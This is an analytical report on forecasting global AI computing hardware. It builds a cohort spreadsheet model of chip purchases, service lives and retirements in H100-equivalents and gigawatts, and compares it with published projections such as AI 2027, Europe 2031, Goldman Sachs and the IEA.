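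A longer accounting life adds no computing power and no operating cash before tax. Zhu explains in *Tech Giants Extending Server Depreciation Period* that the cash for a server leaves when the company pays for it. A forecaster who sees profit rise after an extension should not raise the estimate of what the company can afford.

Later depreciation charges could still affect how much companies are willing to invest. AWS's depreciation rose from 11% of its sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later. Its operating margin was about 38% in both quarters, though it fell as low as 33% in between. More charges will follow because companies don't depreciate assets until they put them into use. Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

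If 65% of the four companies' capex goes to hardware with a six-year life and the rest to buildings with a 25-year life, the $730 billion forecast for 2026 would add about $90 billion to yearly depreciation. The $1.2 trillion forecast for 2027 would add another $147 billion. The total of roughly $235 billion is 43% of the companies' current operating income, although that income already reflects some of the 2026 charge.

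At a 60% cash margin, the companies would need about $390 billion of extra yearly revenue to keep operating income flat. The three largest cloud businesses are adding $157 billion of revenue a year, or $314 billion over two years, and advertising would have to supply much of the rest. If revenue growth doesn't speed up, reported profit could stall around 2028 and make investors less willing to fund the shortfall. This is another reason to prefer the central forecast of 23% capex growth in 2028 to the 54% case.

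## Building a year-by-year projection of the fleet

A forecaster can combine estimates of spending, prices, supply and service life into a projection of total computing power by tracking each year's chips from purchase to retirement. A spreadsheet with one row for each year's purchases and one column for each calendar year is enough. Every input below for 2026 and later is an assumption, and readers can substitute their own.

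### The starting cohorts

Epoch AI publishes its quarterly sales estimates as downloadable spreadsheets. The first four rows are yearly totals of these estimates, but with the lower Trainium2 count that Amazon's disclosure implies. Power is twice the chips' rated draw, to allow for cooling and other equipment.

| Year sold | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
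| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| 2026 (assumed) | 30 | 20.7 |

The 2026 figure of about 30 million adds an assumed 10 million in the fourth quarter to the roughly 20 million sold by September. Spending of $340 billion at the average price assumed for 2026 would buy about 32 million, so the two methods roughly agree. Chips from before 2022 are too few to matter, since Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia implies only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2021.

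### Assumptions for 2027 to 2032

The three spending paths are the same through 2027. In the first, spending grows 20% in 2028 (the central forecast of 23%, less inflation), and the growth rate then falls by three percentage points each year. In the second, spending stays at its 2027 level. In the third, spending falls 40% in 2028 and does not recover. All amounts are in 2027 dollars.

| Year | Fading growth | Flat from 2028 | 40% fall | Price per H100-equivalent | Supply cap (million H100-equivalents) | Million H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
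|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $560bn | $560bn | $560bn | $7,270 | 70 | 2.3 |
| 2028 | $672bn | $560bn | $336bn | $5,590 | 118 | 3.0 |
| 2029 | $786bn | $560bn | $336bn | $4,140 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 2030 | $896bn | $560bn | $336bn | $3,070 | 338 | 5.1 |
| 2031 | $995bn | $560bn | $336bn | $2,270 | 571 | 6.6 |
| 2032 | $1,075bn | $560bn | $336bn | $1,680 | 965 | 8.5 |

The price column assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power in 2028 and 35% more each year after that. The supply cap starts at the 2027 memory limit and grows 69% a year, which assumes that factories produce 30% more gigawatts of chips each year and that each gigawatt does 30% more computing (1.30 × 1.30 = 1.69).

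### The formulas

Purchases are the smaller of what companies can afford and what suppliers can deliver:

Fₜ = min(Sₜ × Pₜ, Cₜ)

Here Cₜ is the supply cap. Pₜ is one divided by the price per H100-equivalent.

Chips sold late in the year come into use in the next one. With a one-quarter delay, that applies to the fourth quarter's sales, which are about 30% of the total in a growing year. The computing power entering service is therefore

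Eₜ = 0.7 × Fₜ + 0.3 × Fₜ₋₁

The delay may be getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by late that year. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would make the full delay longer than the installation time.

The total at the end of year t, which is the start of year t + 1, adds up the survivors of every cohort:

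Kₜ₊₁ = Σ Eᵥ × q(t − v + ½)

Here v is the year a cohort entered service and q is the share still running at a given age. The half year is there because chips enter service throughout the year, so at the end of that year they are on average six months old. Retirements are whatever is missing:

Rₜ = Kₜ + Eₜ − Kₜ₊₁

The projection takes q from a curve in Epoch AI's Nvidia model, for which Epoch AI assumed that service lives follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With an average life of five years, 95% of chips are still running at two and a half years, 63% at four and a half and 16% at six and a half. The same curve covers both failures and planned retirements.

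*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models planned replacements separately from failures and worn-out parts for data centers in space. Planned replacements outnumber the rest by nearly five to one. That ratio depends on assumed failure rates and replacement schedules, but it supports putting more forecasting effort into the owner's plans than into breakdowns.

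In the spreadsheet, the years 2022 to 2032 occupy rows 2 to 12, so 2027 is row 7. Spending is in billions of dollars and prices are in thousands, so the results are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Column | Contents | Formula for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Year | 2027 |
| B | Spending | 560 |
| C | Price per H100-equivalent | 7.27 |
| D | Supply cap | 70 |
| E | Computing power bought | =MIN(B7/C7, D7) |
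| F | Computing power entering service | =0.7\*E7+0.3\*E6 |
| H onward | Survivors, with the years across row 1 | =IF(H$1<$A7, 0, $F7\*(1-NORM.DIST(H$1-$A7+0.5, Life, 1.5, TRUE))) |

For 2022 to 2026, column E holds the starting cohorts instead of a formula, and the first cohort has no earlier year to add. The named cell "Life" contains the average service life. The sum of each column of survivors is that year's total. A second copy of columns E onward, with purchases divided by the H100-equivalents per gigawatt, gives power in gigawatts.

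With a five-year life, the total at the end of 2027 is 58.0 × 0.999 + 25.1 × 0.990 + 11.1 × 0.952 + 4.0 × 0.841 + 1.0 × 0.631 + 0.1 ≈ 97 million H100-equivalents. The same method gives 16 million for the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of what was running then.

### The fading-growth path

| Year | Bought | Entering service | Retired | Total at year end | Power at year end (gigawatts) |
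|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 25 | 0.4 | 41 | 40 |
| 2027 | 70 | 58 | 1.4 | 97 | 65 |
| 2028 | 118 | 104 | 4 | 197 | 98 |
| 2029 | 190 | 168 | 10 | 356 | 136 |
| 2030 | 292 | 261 | 21 | 596 | 177 |
| 2031 | 438 | 394 | 42 | 948 | 220 |
| 2032 | 638 | 578 | 76 | 1,449 | 264 |

(Computing power is in millions of H100-equivalents, and the average life is five years.)

The total grows by a factor of 2.4 in 2027 and 1.5 in 2032. The supply cap limits purchases in 2027 and, very slightly, in 2028. After that, the available money limits them instead.

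Power could become a limit again around 2030, because the cap covers chips but not electricity. This path adds 137 gigawatts between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Gartner expects the power needs of all data centers to rise by 158 gigawatts, so AI would have to account for 87% of that increase. The flat path adds 102 gigawatts over the same years, or 65% of Gartner's increase, which is more plausible.

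### Three spending paths and three service lives

The table compares the nine combinations in 2032. Its last two columns give the share of that year's chip spending needed to replace the computing power of retired chips, or to refill the electrical capacity they had used. Neither is an extra cost, since the spending paths already include replacement.

| Spending path | Service life | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Retired in 2032 (million) | Power (gigawatts) | Spending share to restore computing power | Spending share to refill power |
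|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading growth | 3 years | 1,128 | 200 | 182 | 31% | 61% |
| Fading growth | 5 years | 1,449 | 76 | 264 | 12% | 38% |
| Fading growth | 8 years | 1,589 | 10 | 327 | 2% | 11% |
| Flat from 2028 | 3 years | 653 | 135 | 110 | 40% | 85% |
| Flat from 2028 | 5 years | 879 | 64 | 173 | 19% | 65% |
| Flat from 2028 | 8 years | 1,002 | 10 | 231 | 3% | 21% |
| 40% fall | 3 years | 394 | 86 | 67 | 43% | 95% |
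| 40% fall | 5 years | 544 | 49 | 111 | 24% | 90% |
| 40% fall | 8 years | 643 | 9 | 164 | 5% | 35% |

The projected total depends more on spending than on service life. With five-year lives, the total under fading growth is 2.7 times the total after a 40% fall. Lengthening lives from three years to eight multiplies the total by only 1.4 to 1.6. A six-year life is the better-supported starting point for planned retirement, and it gives a total of 1,525 million under fading growth, 5% more than a five-year life.

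Computing power keeps growing even when spending stays flat or falls. On the flat path, it rises ninefold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2032, because each year's spending buys more computing power than the last year's and most old chips are still running. After a 40% fall in spending, it still grows three and a half times between 2028 and 2032.

The fall has a much larger effect on construction. If chips last five years, retirements in 2032 free about 21 gigawatts, and that year's new chips need 23. Owners could put nearly all their new chips in existing buildings, so total power would barely grow.

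### Why service life matters more as growth slows

A short derivation explains these results. Suppose sales of computing power grow by a factor of g each year, so that sales at time t are proportional to gᵗ. Everything ever sold up to time T then adds up to gᵀ ÷ ln g. Everything sold more than L years ago adds up to gᵀ⁻ᴸ ÷ ln g. Dividing the second by the first gives the share older than L years:

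share older than L years = g⁻ᴸ

At growth of 2.5 times a year, this gives the shares quoted earlier of 6% for three years and 1% for five. At 1.3 times a year, the shares are 46% and 27%. If every chip lasted exactly L years, these would also be the shares of computing power that owners had retired.

The same number gives the share of new purchases that replaces retiring chips. Chips retiring today were sold L years ago, when sales were g⁻ᴸ times today's. On the flat path, purchases grow 35% a year and chips last five years, so replacements make up 1.35⁻⁵, or 22%, of purchases. The model's figure for 2032 is slightly lower, at 19%, because purchases grew faster in earlier years.

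Variation in service life raises the retired share because the youngest cohorts are the largest, so even a few early retirements from them add noticeably to the total. With the survival curve used here and growth of 2.5 times a year, owners would have retired about 14% of all computing power ever sold if chips lasted three years on average, compared with 6% under the simple formula. If chips lasted five years on average, the share would be about 3% instead of 1%. A forecaster who expects short service lives therefore needs the whole curve, but the simple formula is close enough for longer ones.

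Assuming the wrong service life can misstate how much hardware exists while barely changing the growth rate. In Epoch AI's Nvidia model, assuming three-year lives instead of nine-year ones lowered the total by about a quarter.

The fleet is now very young, with about 2% of running computing power at the end of 2026 coming from chips more than three years old. If chips last five years, that share reaches 16% by the end of 2032 under fading growth, 21% on the flat path and 24% after a 40% fall. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so their share of electricity use is higher, at 29%, 37% and 41% respectively.

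Li's estimates imply that chips sold before mid-2025 supplied about 38% of 8-bit computing power a year later, but only 22% of the capacity to run AI agents. Service life therefore matters less in a forecast of agent capacity than in one of 8-bit computing power.

### The replacement wave

Retirements stay low for several years and then rise quickly as the large cohorts of 2025 to 2027 reach the end of their lives. Those cohorts total 94 million H100-equivalents and draw 60 gigawatts. With a five-year average life, they retire as follows:

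| Year | Computing power retired (million H100-equivalents) | Power freed (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 | 2 |
| 2029 | 7 | 6 |
| 2030 | 15 | 11 |
| 2031 | 21 | 14 |
| 2032 | 22 | 13 |
| 2033 | 15 | 8 |
| 2034 | 8 | 4 |

A three-year service life moves the whole wave two years earlier, with the most power freed in 2029, and an eight-year life moves it three years later, with the peak in 2034. Spending after 2027 doesn't change the size of this wave, since these chips will already be in place.

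Spending determines how large the retirement wave is relative to new purchases. The 21 million H100-equivalents retired in 2031 equal 5% of that year's purchases if spending growth fades, and 14% after a 40% fall in spending. Measured in electrical power, the shares are 20% and 60%. Chip suppliers would see modest replacement demand if owners only restored the lost computing power, and much more if they refilled the vacated space.

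### What replacing a cohort costs

If price-performance grows by a fraction p each year, replacing the computing power of a cohort L years old costs (1 + p)⁻ᴸ of the cohort's original price. For a five-year-old cohort, this is 1.49⁻⁵, or about 14%, at 49% annual growth, and 22% at the 35% assumed for later years.

Refilling the same megawatts costs more because each megawatt now holds far more computing power. If energy efficiency grows by a fraction h each year, the cost relative to the original price is

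((1 + h) ÷ (1 + p))ᴸ

If energy efficiency grows 30% a year and price-performance grows 49%, filling the power capacity freed by retiring five-year-old chips costs 51% of what those chips originally cost. That is 3.7 times the cost of replacing only the lost computing power. If efficiency and price-performance grow at the same rate, filling the freed capacity costs as much as the original chips did.

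The 2025 cohort gives an even larger difference because Rubin is a big step in efficiency. Buyers paid $196 billion for 13.6 million H100-equivalents.

| Replacing the 2025 cohort in 2030 | Computing power bought (million H100-equivalents) | Chip cost | Share of original price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the computing power | 13.6 | $42bn | 21% |
| Refill 15.4 gigawatts | 78 | $239bn | 122% |

The larger amount buys almost six times as much computing power, so most of it is really expansion in an old building.

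### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects total computing power. The baseline is fading growth and a five-year hardware life.

| Input | Low and high cases | End of 2028 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending after 2027 | 40% fall; growth 10 points higher each year | −21% to 0% | −62% to +29% |
| Price-performance growth | 20 points lower or higher in 2027, then 10 points | −10% to 0% | −34% to +29% |
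| Spending in 2027 | $370bn; $740bn | −23% to 0% | −34% to +23% |
| Service life | 3 years; 8 years | −15% to +3% | −22% to +10% |
| Supply | 62 million in 2027, then slower growth; no cap | −13% to +4% | −27% to 0% |
| Installation delay | Two quarters; one month | −14% to +12% | −10% to +8% |
| Computing power at the start of 2027 | 20% lower; 20% higher | −5% to +5% | Under 1% |

(Slower supply growth means 15% more gigawatts a year instead of 30%.)

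Over two years, the installation delay has the largest effect on the total, although no single input dominates and forecasters rarely discuss the delay. Spending above the forecast would add nothing by the end of 2028 because suppliers can't deliver more chips, but spending below it could lower the total.

Over six years, spending after 2027 matters most, followed by price-performance and the level of spending in 2027. The starting total hardly matters, because nearly all the chips running in 2032 have yet to be built. Forecasters should therefore focus on demand and finance when looking six years ahead, rather than on deliveries and installation, which matter most over two years.

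Two of these results depend on how the model works. The supply cap sets the upper limits for spending and price-performance. Better chips would probably raise that cap, so the upside for price-performance is understated. Most of the effect of service life comes from the three-year case, which has little evidence behind it. Extending service life from five to eight years changes the 2028 total by only 3%.

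Using the same service life for every cohort is also a simplification, because owners may replace chips early when a new generation brings a large gain. Giving each cohort its own "Life" value in the spreadsheet can account for this.

### Ranges from random sampling

Changing one input at a time doesn't give a range for the total. For that, the forecaster can run a Monte Carlo simulation on the whole spreadsheet, with several thousand draws. If an input has a median and a 90% range from low to high, the formula

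=median\*EXP(NORM.S.INV(RAND())\*LN(high/low)/3.29)

draws from a log-normal distribution, which can't fall below zero. Epoch AI samples chip shipments from log-normal distributions in its estimate of memory shipments.

The projection should treat errors in growth rates as persisting from year to year, as the errors in capex forecasts did in 2025 and 2026. If price-performance grows 45% a year instead of 35%, a dollar buys 43% more computing power after five years. If the projection drew a separate error of that size for each year, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical difference after five years would be only 17%.

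Inputs also have to vary together, because a shortage raises chip prices, cuts deliveries and makes owners keep old chips longer. If supply follows the low case in the table above and chips last five years, the total in 2032 is 1,052 million H100-equivalents. Drawing supply and chip life independently would sometimes combine this shortage with three-year lives and give 812 million, as if owners were scrapping working chips that they couldn't replace. If the shortage instead extends lives to six years, the total is 1,114 million. Higher prices need no separate deduction, because the calculation already accounts for the same spending buying fewer chips.

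In a slump, lower rents make owners retire chips sooner, but weak demand also makes new chips cheaper. After a 40% fall in spending, cutting the average life from five years to four lowers the 2032 total from 544 million to 478 million. If chip prices are also 20% lower from 2028, the total rises to 593 million. Cheaper chips more than offset the earlier retirements, so a slump scenario that leaves prices unchanged underestimates computing power.

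A simple way to link inputs is to draw one random number for how tight the market is and use it in several formulas. Each linked input depends on 0.7 × the shared number + 0.7 × its own random number, which gives any two inputs a correlation of about 0.5. When the shared number is high, the supply cap should fall and service life should rise. The market starts out tight, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

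A forecaster can approximate the sampling by hand with nine runs, which combine low, middle and high demand with tight, middle and loose supply. The three demand cases are weighted 20%, 60% and 20%, as are the three supply cases, and these weights are judgments. Low demand is the 40% fall with four-year hardware lives and cheaper chips. High demand is growth 10 points above the fading path. Hardware lasts six years in any run where supply keeps purchases well below what buyers could afford.

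| End of year | Central case | 80% range, demand and supply only | Approximate range with the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 197 million | 160–205 million | 130–225 million |
| 2032 | 1.4 billion | 0.6–1.9 billion | 0.5–2.2 billion |

The last column gives a range that combines the errors from 2027 spending, price-performance, installation delay and the starting total as if they were independent. The range is rougher than a full sampling run would give, and it depends heavily on the 20% weight given to a fall in spending. Even so, the gap between the low and high ends widens from less than a factor of two in 2028 to more than a factor of four in 2032.

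## Published projections and how earlier ones fared

The cohort model's central path has about 600 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2030, drawing 177 gigawatts. Published projections of power use in 2030 range from less than half that to more than double. Forecasters disagree about growth, what counts as AI capacity, and how much of it already exists.

### The main projections

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* appeared in April 2025 as part of AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. Dean projected that total computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. This is the product of a 1.35-fold annual increase in computing power per unit of silicon, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and a 1.65-fold annual increase in silicon production.

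The 1.65 figure is based on output of packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected manufacturers to beat their announced plans and double their output each year, then divided that doubling by 1.2 because newer parts are harder to make. Chips stay usable for about four years, so retirements remove only about 5 million of the 105 million H100-equivalents made by the end of 2027.

Beyond 2027, the project's numbers are less consistent. Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in silicon output to about 1.25 times a year. Growing the forecast's 2027 output at that rate, with constant power per unit of silicon, gives about 220 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, cites 435 gigawatts from the project's 2025 spreadsheet. The project has since lowered this to 300. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*,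 as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction, so it doesn't supply a replacement forecast.

Europe 2031 projects growth from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to 373 in 2031, with the yearly growth factor falling from 2.2 to 1.25. It attributes the slowdown mainly to lithography. But according to an earlier version of the text, the final growth factor (373 ÷ 300 ≈ 1.24) comes from fitting an S-shaped curve to the AI Futures Project's numbers, so it is not an independent estimate of how fast lithography can expand.

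Europe 2031 then checks its projection against lithography capacity. If half of all EUV capacity goes to AI chips, the machines could produce 390–430 gigawatts of them between 2026 and 2031. The comparison doesn't mention retirements. If chips last five years, nearly all of the original 30 gigawatts and about 23 of the 36 added in 2026 will have been retired by the end of 2031. Factories would then have to make almost 400 gigawatts of chips, even without replacing any added after 2026, which leaves little room under the limit.

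Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, estimated that one AI lab could devote 100 million H100-equivalent chips to a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Dean assumed that the leading lab would come to use about 20% of the world's computing power and, until 2027, devote 40% of its share to training. With those shares, Epoch AI's estimate implies a world total of 1.25 billion H100-equivalents, with a range of 250 million to 5 billion.

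In Goldman Sachs's projection, Lee and Greenbaum calculate total spending on computing hardware from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue, assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of that spending. They convert the total into a number of Rubin GPUs at $80,500 each, including the server, then add the cost of buildings at $15 million per megawatt and new power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt. They call the result a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

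| Projection | Quantity | Starting point | Growth | Supply | Retirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (2025) | H100-equivalents | 10m in March 2025 | 2.25× a year | Packaging and memory set the pace | After about 4 years | 100m and 62 GW at end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031 (2026) | Power | 30 GW at start of 2026 | 2.2× a year, slowing to 1.25× | Lithography as a check | None stated | 373 GW in 2031 |
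| Epoch AI (2024) | Chips for one training run | Chipmakers' capacity | Planned expansion and better chips | Packaging and memory | Not specified | 100m in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs (2026) | Capex | $765bn in 2026 | Nvidia revenue estimates | Shortages delay spending | Affects depreciation only | $7.6tn over 2026–2031 |

### How chip life changes the $7.6 trillion

Lee and Greenbaum describe the useful life of chips as the most influential assumption, but their baseline does not use it. They start from expected chip sales, which already include replacements. In their published test, varying the useful life from three to seven years changes yearly depreciation but not capex.

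How long chips last determines how much of the purchased hardware is still running. Each GPU costs about $131,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and draws 3.6 kilowatts, including cooling. The $7.6 trillion, of which $4.7 trillion goes to computing hardware, therefore buys about 58 million GPUs that together draw 209 gigawatts. The table applies the cohort model's survival curve to these purchases.

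| Average chip life | Power of chips running at end of 2031 | Change in hardware spending needed to have 180 GW running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 120 GW | +$2.3tn |
| 5 years | 180 GW | – |
| 7 years | 215 GW | −$0.8tn |

The last column assumes that owners install enough new chips to use all the electrical power that the old ones used. Restoring only the lost computing power would cost much less, which may be why Lee and Greenbaum put the effect of chip life at only "hundreds of billions of dollars".

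### Converting the projections to gigawatts

Several other organizations have published figures for 2030. Bain (2025) projected that computing demand could reach 200 gigawatts. Structure Research forecast 150 gigawatts of AI data center capacity (*AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030*, 2026). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple, which would mean about 80 gigawatts if today's chips draw about 26.

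The table converts electrical power to computing power at 3.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the cohort model's average for 2030. A faster-growing fleet would have newer chips, and so somewhat more computing power per gigawatt.

| Projection for 2030 | Power (gigawatts) | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 | 1,480 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 300 | 1,020 |
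| Bain | 200 | 680 |
| Cohort model, fading growth | 177 | 600 |
| Goldman Sachs, five-year chip life | About 155 | 530 |
| Structure Research | 150 | 510 |
| IEA | About 80 | 270 |

Europe 2031's total for 2031 is 1.7 times the cohort model's 220 gigawatts, more because of a higher starting point than faster growth. Its starting point is 1.4 times as high because it includes all data center capacity, while the cohort model includes only chips in service, which totaled about 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Faster growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2. The two projections have nearly the same growth rate in 2031, but lithography determines it in one and slower spending in the other.

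Structure Research starts from a much lower figure still, 2.3 gigawatts of AI capacity in mid-2026, presumably because it counts only a narrow class of sites. Its projected growth is therefore 66-fold. Comparing that with Europe 2031's twelvefold increase would be meaningless, although the two projections' end points differ by only about a factor of two.

Goldman Sachs's baseline implies about $1.0 trillion of hardware spending in 2031, compared with $1.4 trillion on the central path once servers are included. S&P Global (2026) is closer to Goldman and projects that revenue from hardware for training and running models will rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030.

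Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA's outlook involves $4 trillion of spending by 2030, about two-thirds of what Goldman's baseline implies for the same years. The IEA's lower figure reflects a real difference in expected growth. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that growth could be stronger after 2030.

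The AI Futures Project's projection of 300 gigawatts is the hardest to reconcile with power forecasts. Gartner expects all data centers together to need 290 gigawatts in 2030, and Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) quotes a forecast of 200 gigawatts from JLL, a property company. Either AI companies will find far more power than these forecasters expect, or projections based on chip supply overstate how much hardware will run.

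Europe 2031 builds on the AI Futures Project's work, which in turn uses Epoch AI's trends, so agreement among the three projections is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Several forecasters also benefit from high projections. Goldman Sachs earns fees by arranging the bond and share sales that pay for data centers. Bain advises companies on such investments, and JLL earns money from data center property. Google DeepMind, whose parent company designs TPUs, commissioned Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, although Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. Europe 2031 argues for building more data centers in Europe. These interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but forecasts of AI hardware have more often been too low than too high.

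### How the AI 2027 forecast has fared

Dean's forecast gave yearly figures for computing power, dollars and gigawatts, so each can be compared with what happened. Its hardware cost covers servers and networks, so the outcomes below add 38% to accelerator spending to cover the rest of the server, though they still leave out some networking. The 2026 outcomes are estimates because the year isn't over.

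| Measure | 2025 forecast | 2025 outcome | 2026 forecast | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold | 11m | 13.6m | 25m | 30m |
| Hardware spending | $275bn | $270bn | $500bn | $470bn |
| Hardware cost per H100-equivalent | $25,000 | $19,900 | $20,000 | $15,600 |
| H100-equivalents running at year end | 18m | 16m | 40m | 41m |
| Power at year end | 15 GW | 21 GW | 29 GW | 40 GW |

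The error in computing power sold is the error in spending multiplied by the error in price-performance:

2025: 0.98 × 1.26 ≈ 1.24

2026: 0.94 × 1.28 ≈ 1.20

Dean forecast spending almost exactly but underestimated how much computing power it would buy. In 2026 the two errors partly cancel, so the computing power forecast looks slightly more accurate than the price-performance forecast.

Dean's spending forecast for 2025 was right partly by luck, because its capex figure was too low and its AI server share too high, and the two errors nearly canceled. The forecast used the $320 billion of capex that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had planned, and assumed that 57% would go to AI servers. The four companies spent about $415 billion. They and Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, probably spent about $190 billion on AI servers, so the share for the four was at most about 46%.

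Two errors also cancelled out in Dean's projection of running chips, which is why its 2026 total was close. Dean put the stock at 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's sales estimates imply about 2 million. The projected growth was then too slow, which offset the high starting point.

The price-performance forecast was further off in Dean's own unit, which rates each chip by its speed in its fastest number format. By that measure, companies bought about 16 million H100-equivalents in 2025, almost 50% more than forecast. The accuracy of the Rubin forecast also depends on the format. Dean expected Rubin to equal six H100s at 16-bit arithmetic, but it equals about four at 16-bit and nearly nine at 8-bit.

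The apparent error in power comes almost entirely from how much power is counted per chip. Dean allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 with its cooling and other equipment, while doubling the chip's rated draw gives 1,400. With Dean's allowance, the outcomes would be about 15 and 28 gigawatts, very close to the forecast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a draw of over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, but that figure covered the chips alone. Comparing it with Dean's 15 gigawatts would wrongly make the forecast look too high.

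The forecast for the leading AI lab was also close. Dean expected the lab to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, which averages about 1 million. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

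That revenue comparison comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They judged growth in computing power "mostly on pace". Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, which include AI abilities, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the sales data support their assessment of hardware.

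### Which methods did better

Extrapolating a simple trend would have been slightly more accurate than Dean's detailed model. Epoch AI's early estimate for Nvidia chips was growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019. Applied to the same 2024 figure of 5 million H100-equivalents, that rate gives sales of 11.5 million in 2025 and 26.5 million in 2026. These are 15% and 12% below the outcomes, compared with 19% and 17% for Dean's figures.

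Simple extrapolation performed well when it used a long trend and badly when an unusual year dominated the data, so the choice of period matters more than the simplicity of the method. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of 3.3 times a year, using data that included the surge of 2023. Applied to 2025 sales, this rate gives about 45 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 50% more than the current estimate.

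Europe 2031's growth rate may also be too high for its first year. At 2.2 times a year, power use would have reached 66 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The cohort model's estimate for chips in service grew by a factor of about 1.9. Using 1.9 for 2026 and leaving later growth unchanged would lower the 2031 total from 373 gigawatts to about 320.

Unlike a trend, Dean's model shows which assumption failed when a forecast is wrong. It also used suppliers' plans while allowing for their tendency to exceed them. Those plans were a better guide than the expectation of capex analysts in September 2025 that the boom would fade.

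Bain's 2025 projection shows how converting gigawatts to dollars can go wrong. Bain estimated that reaching 200 gigawatts would take about $500 billion of capital investment a year, which it called a staggering sum, but four companies alone plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Going from 26 gigawatts to 200 in five years means adding about 35 a year, so Bain's figure works out at about $14 million per megawatt. Lee and Greenbaum allow roughly that much for the building alone, and closer to $36 million once chips and power supply are included.

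Dean's projection for 2027 has a similar weakness. Hardware would make up $900 billion of the $1 trillion in total data center spending, leaving $100 billion to house and power another 33 gigawatts. That is about $3 million per megawatt, a fifth of Lee and Greenbaum's figure for buildings. The $1 trillion total is almost certainly wrong, though the forecast for chips may still hold.

### How wide the ranges should be

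Dean, Europe 2031 and Goldman Sachs each give a single path for total computing power. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate spanned a factor of 20. That range looks excessive for a forecast of the total, but it was reasonable for a single training run, whose size also depends on how labs divide up the world's chips.

Revisions give some idea of how uncertain long-range forecasts are. The AI Futures Project cut its 2030 figure by 31% in about a year. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF raised its forecast for US data center demand in 2035 from about 78 gigawatts in April 2025 to 106 that December and 194 in July 2026. A range around the April 2025 forecast that excluded a doubling would have excluded BNEF's own forecast 15 months later. The outcome for 2035 is still unknown, so the revisions don't prove the earlier figures wrong, but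 they show that those figures deserved little trust.

For forecasts one to two years ahead, past errors suggest a range of about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate. That range covers Dean's errors in both units and the 3.3-times trend, though the sample is small and comes entirely from a boom. Over five or six years, errors in yearly growth compound. Dean's sales forecast implied growth of 2.24 times a year between 2024 and 2026, and actual growth was about 2.40 times. That 7% difference would compound to a factor of 1.5 after six years, even without a crash or a change in chip design.

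By this standard, the cohort model's range for 2032, 0.5 to 2.2 billion H100-equivalents, is wide enough, but the upper end of its range for 2028, 130 to 225 million, is too low. It is only 14% above the central estimate because the model caps purchases at expected supply. Suppliers beat Dean's forecast by 20% or more in both 2025 and 2026, and raising the upper end to about 300 million would allow for them to do so again.
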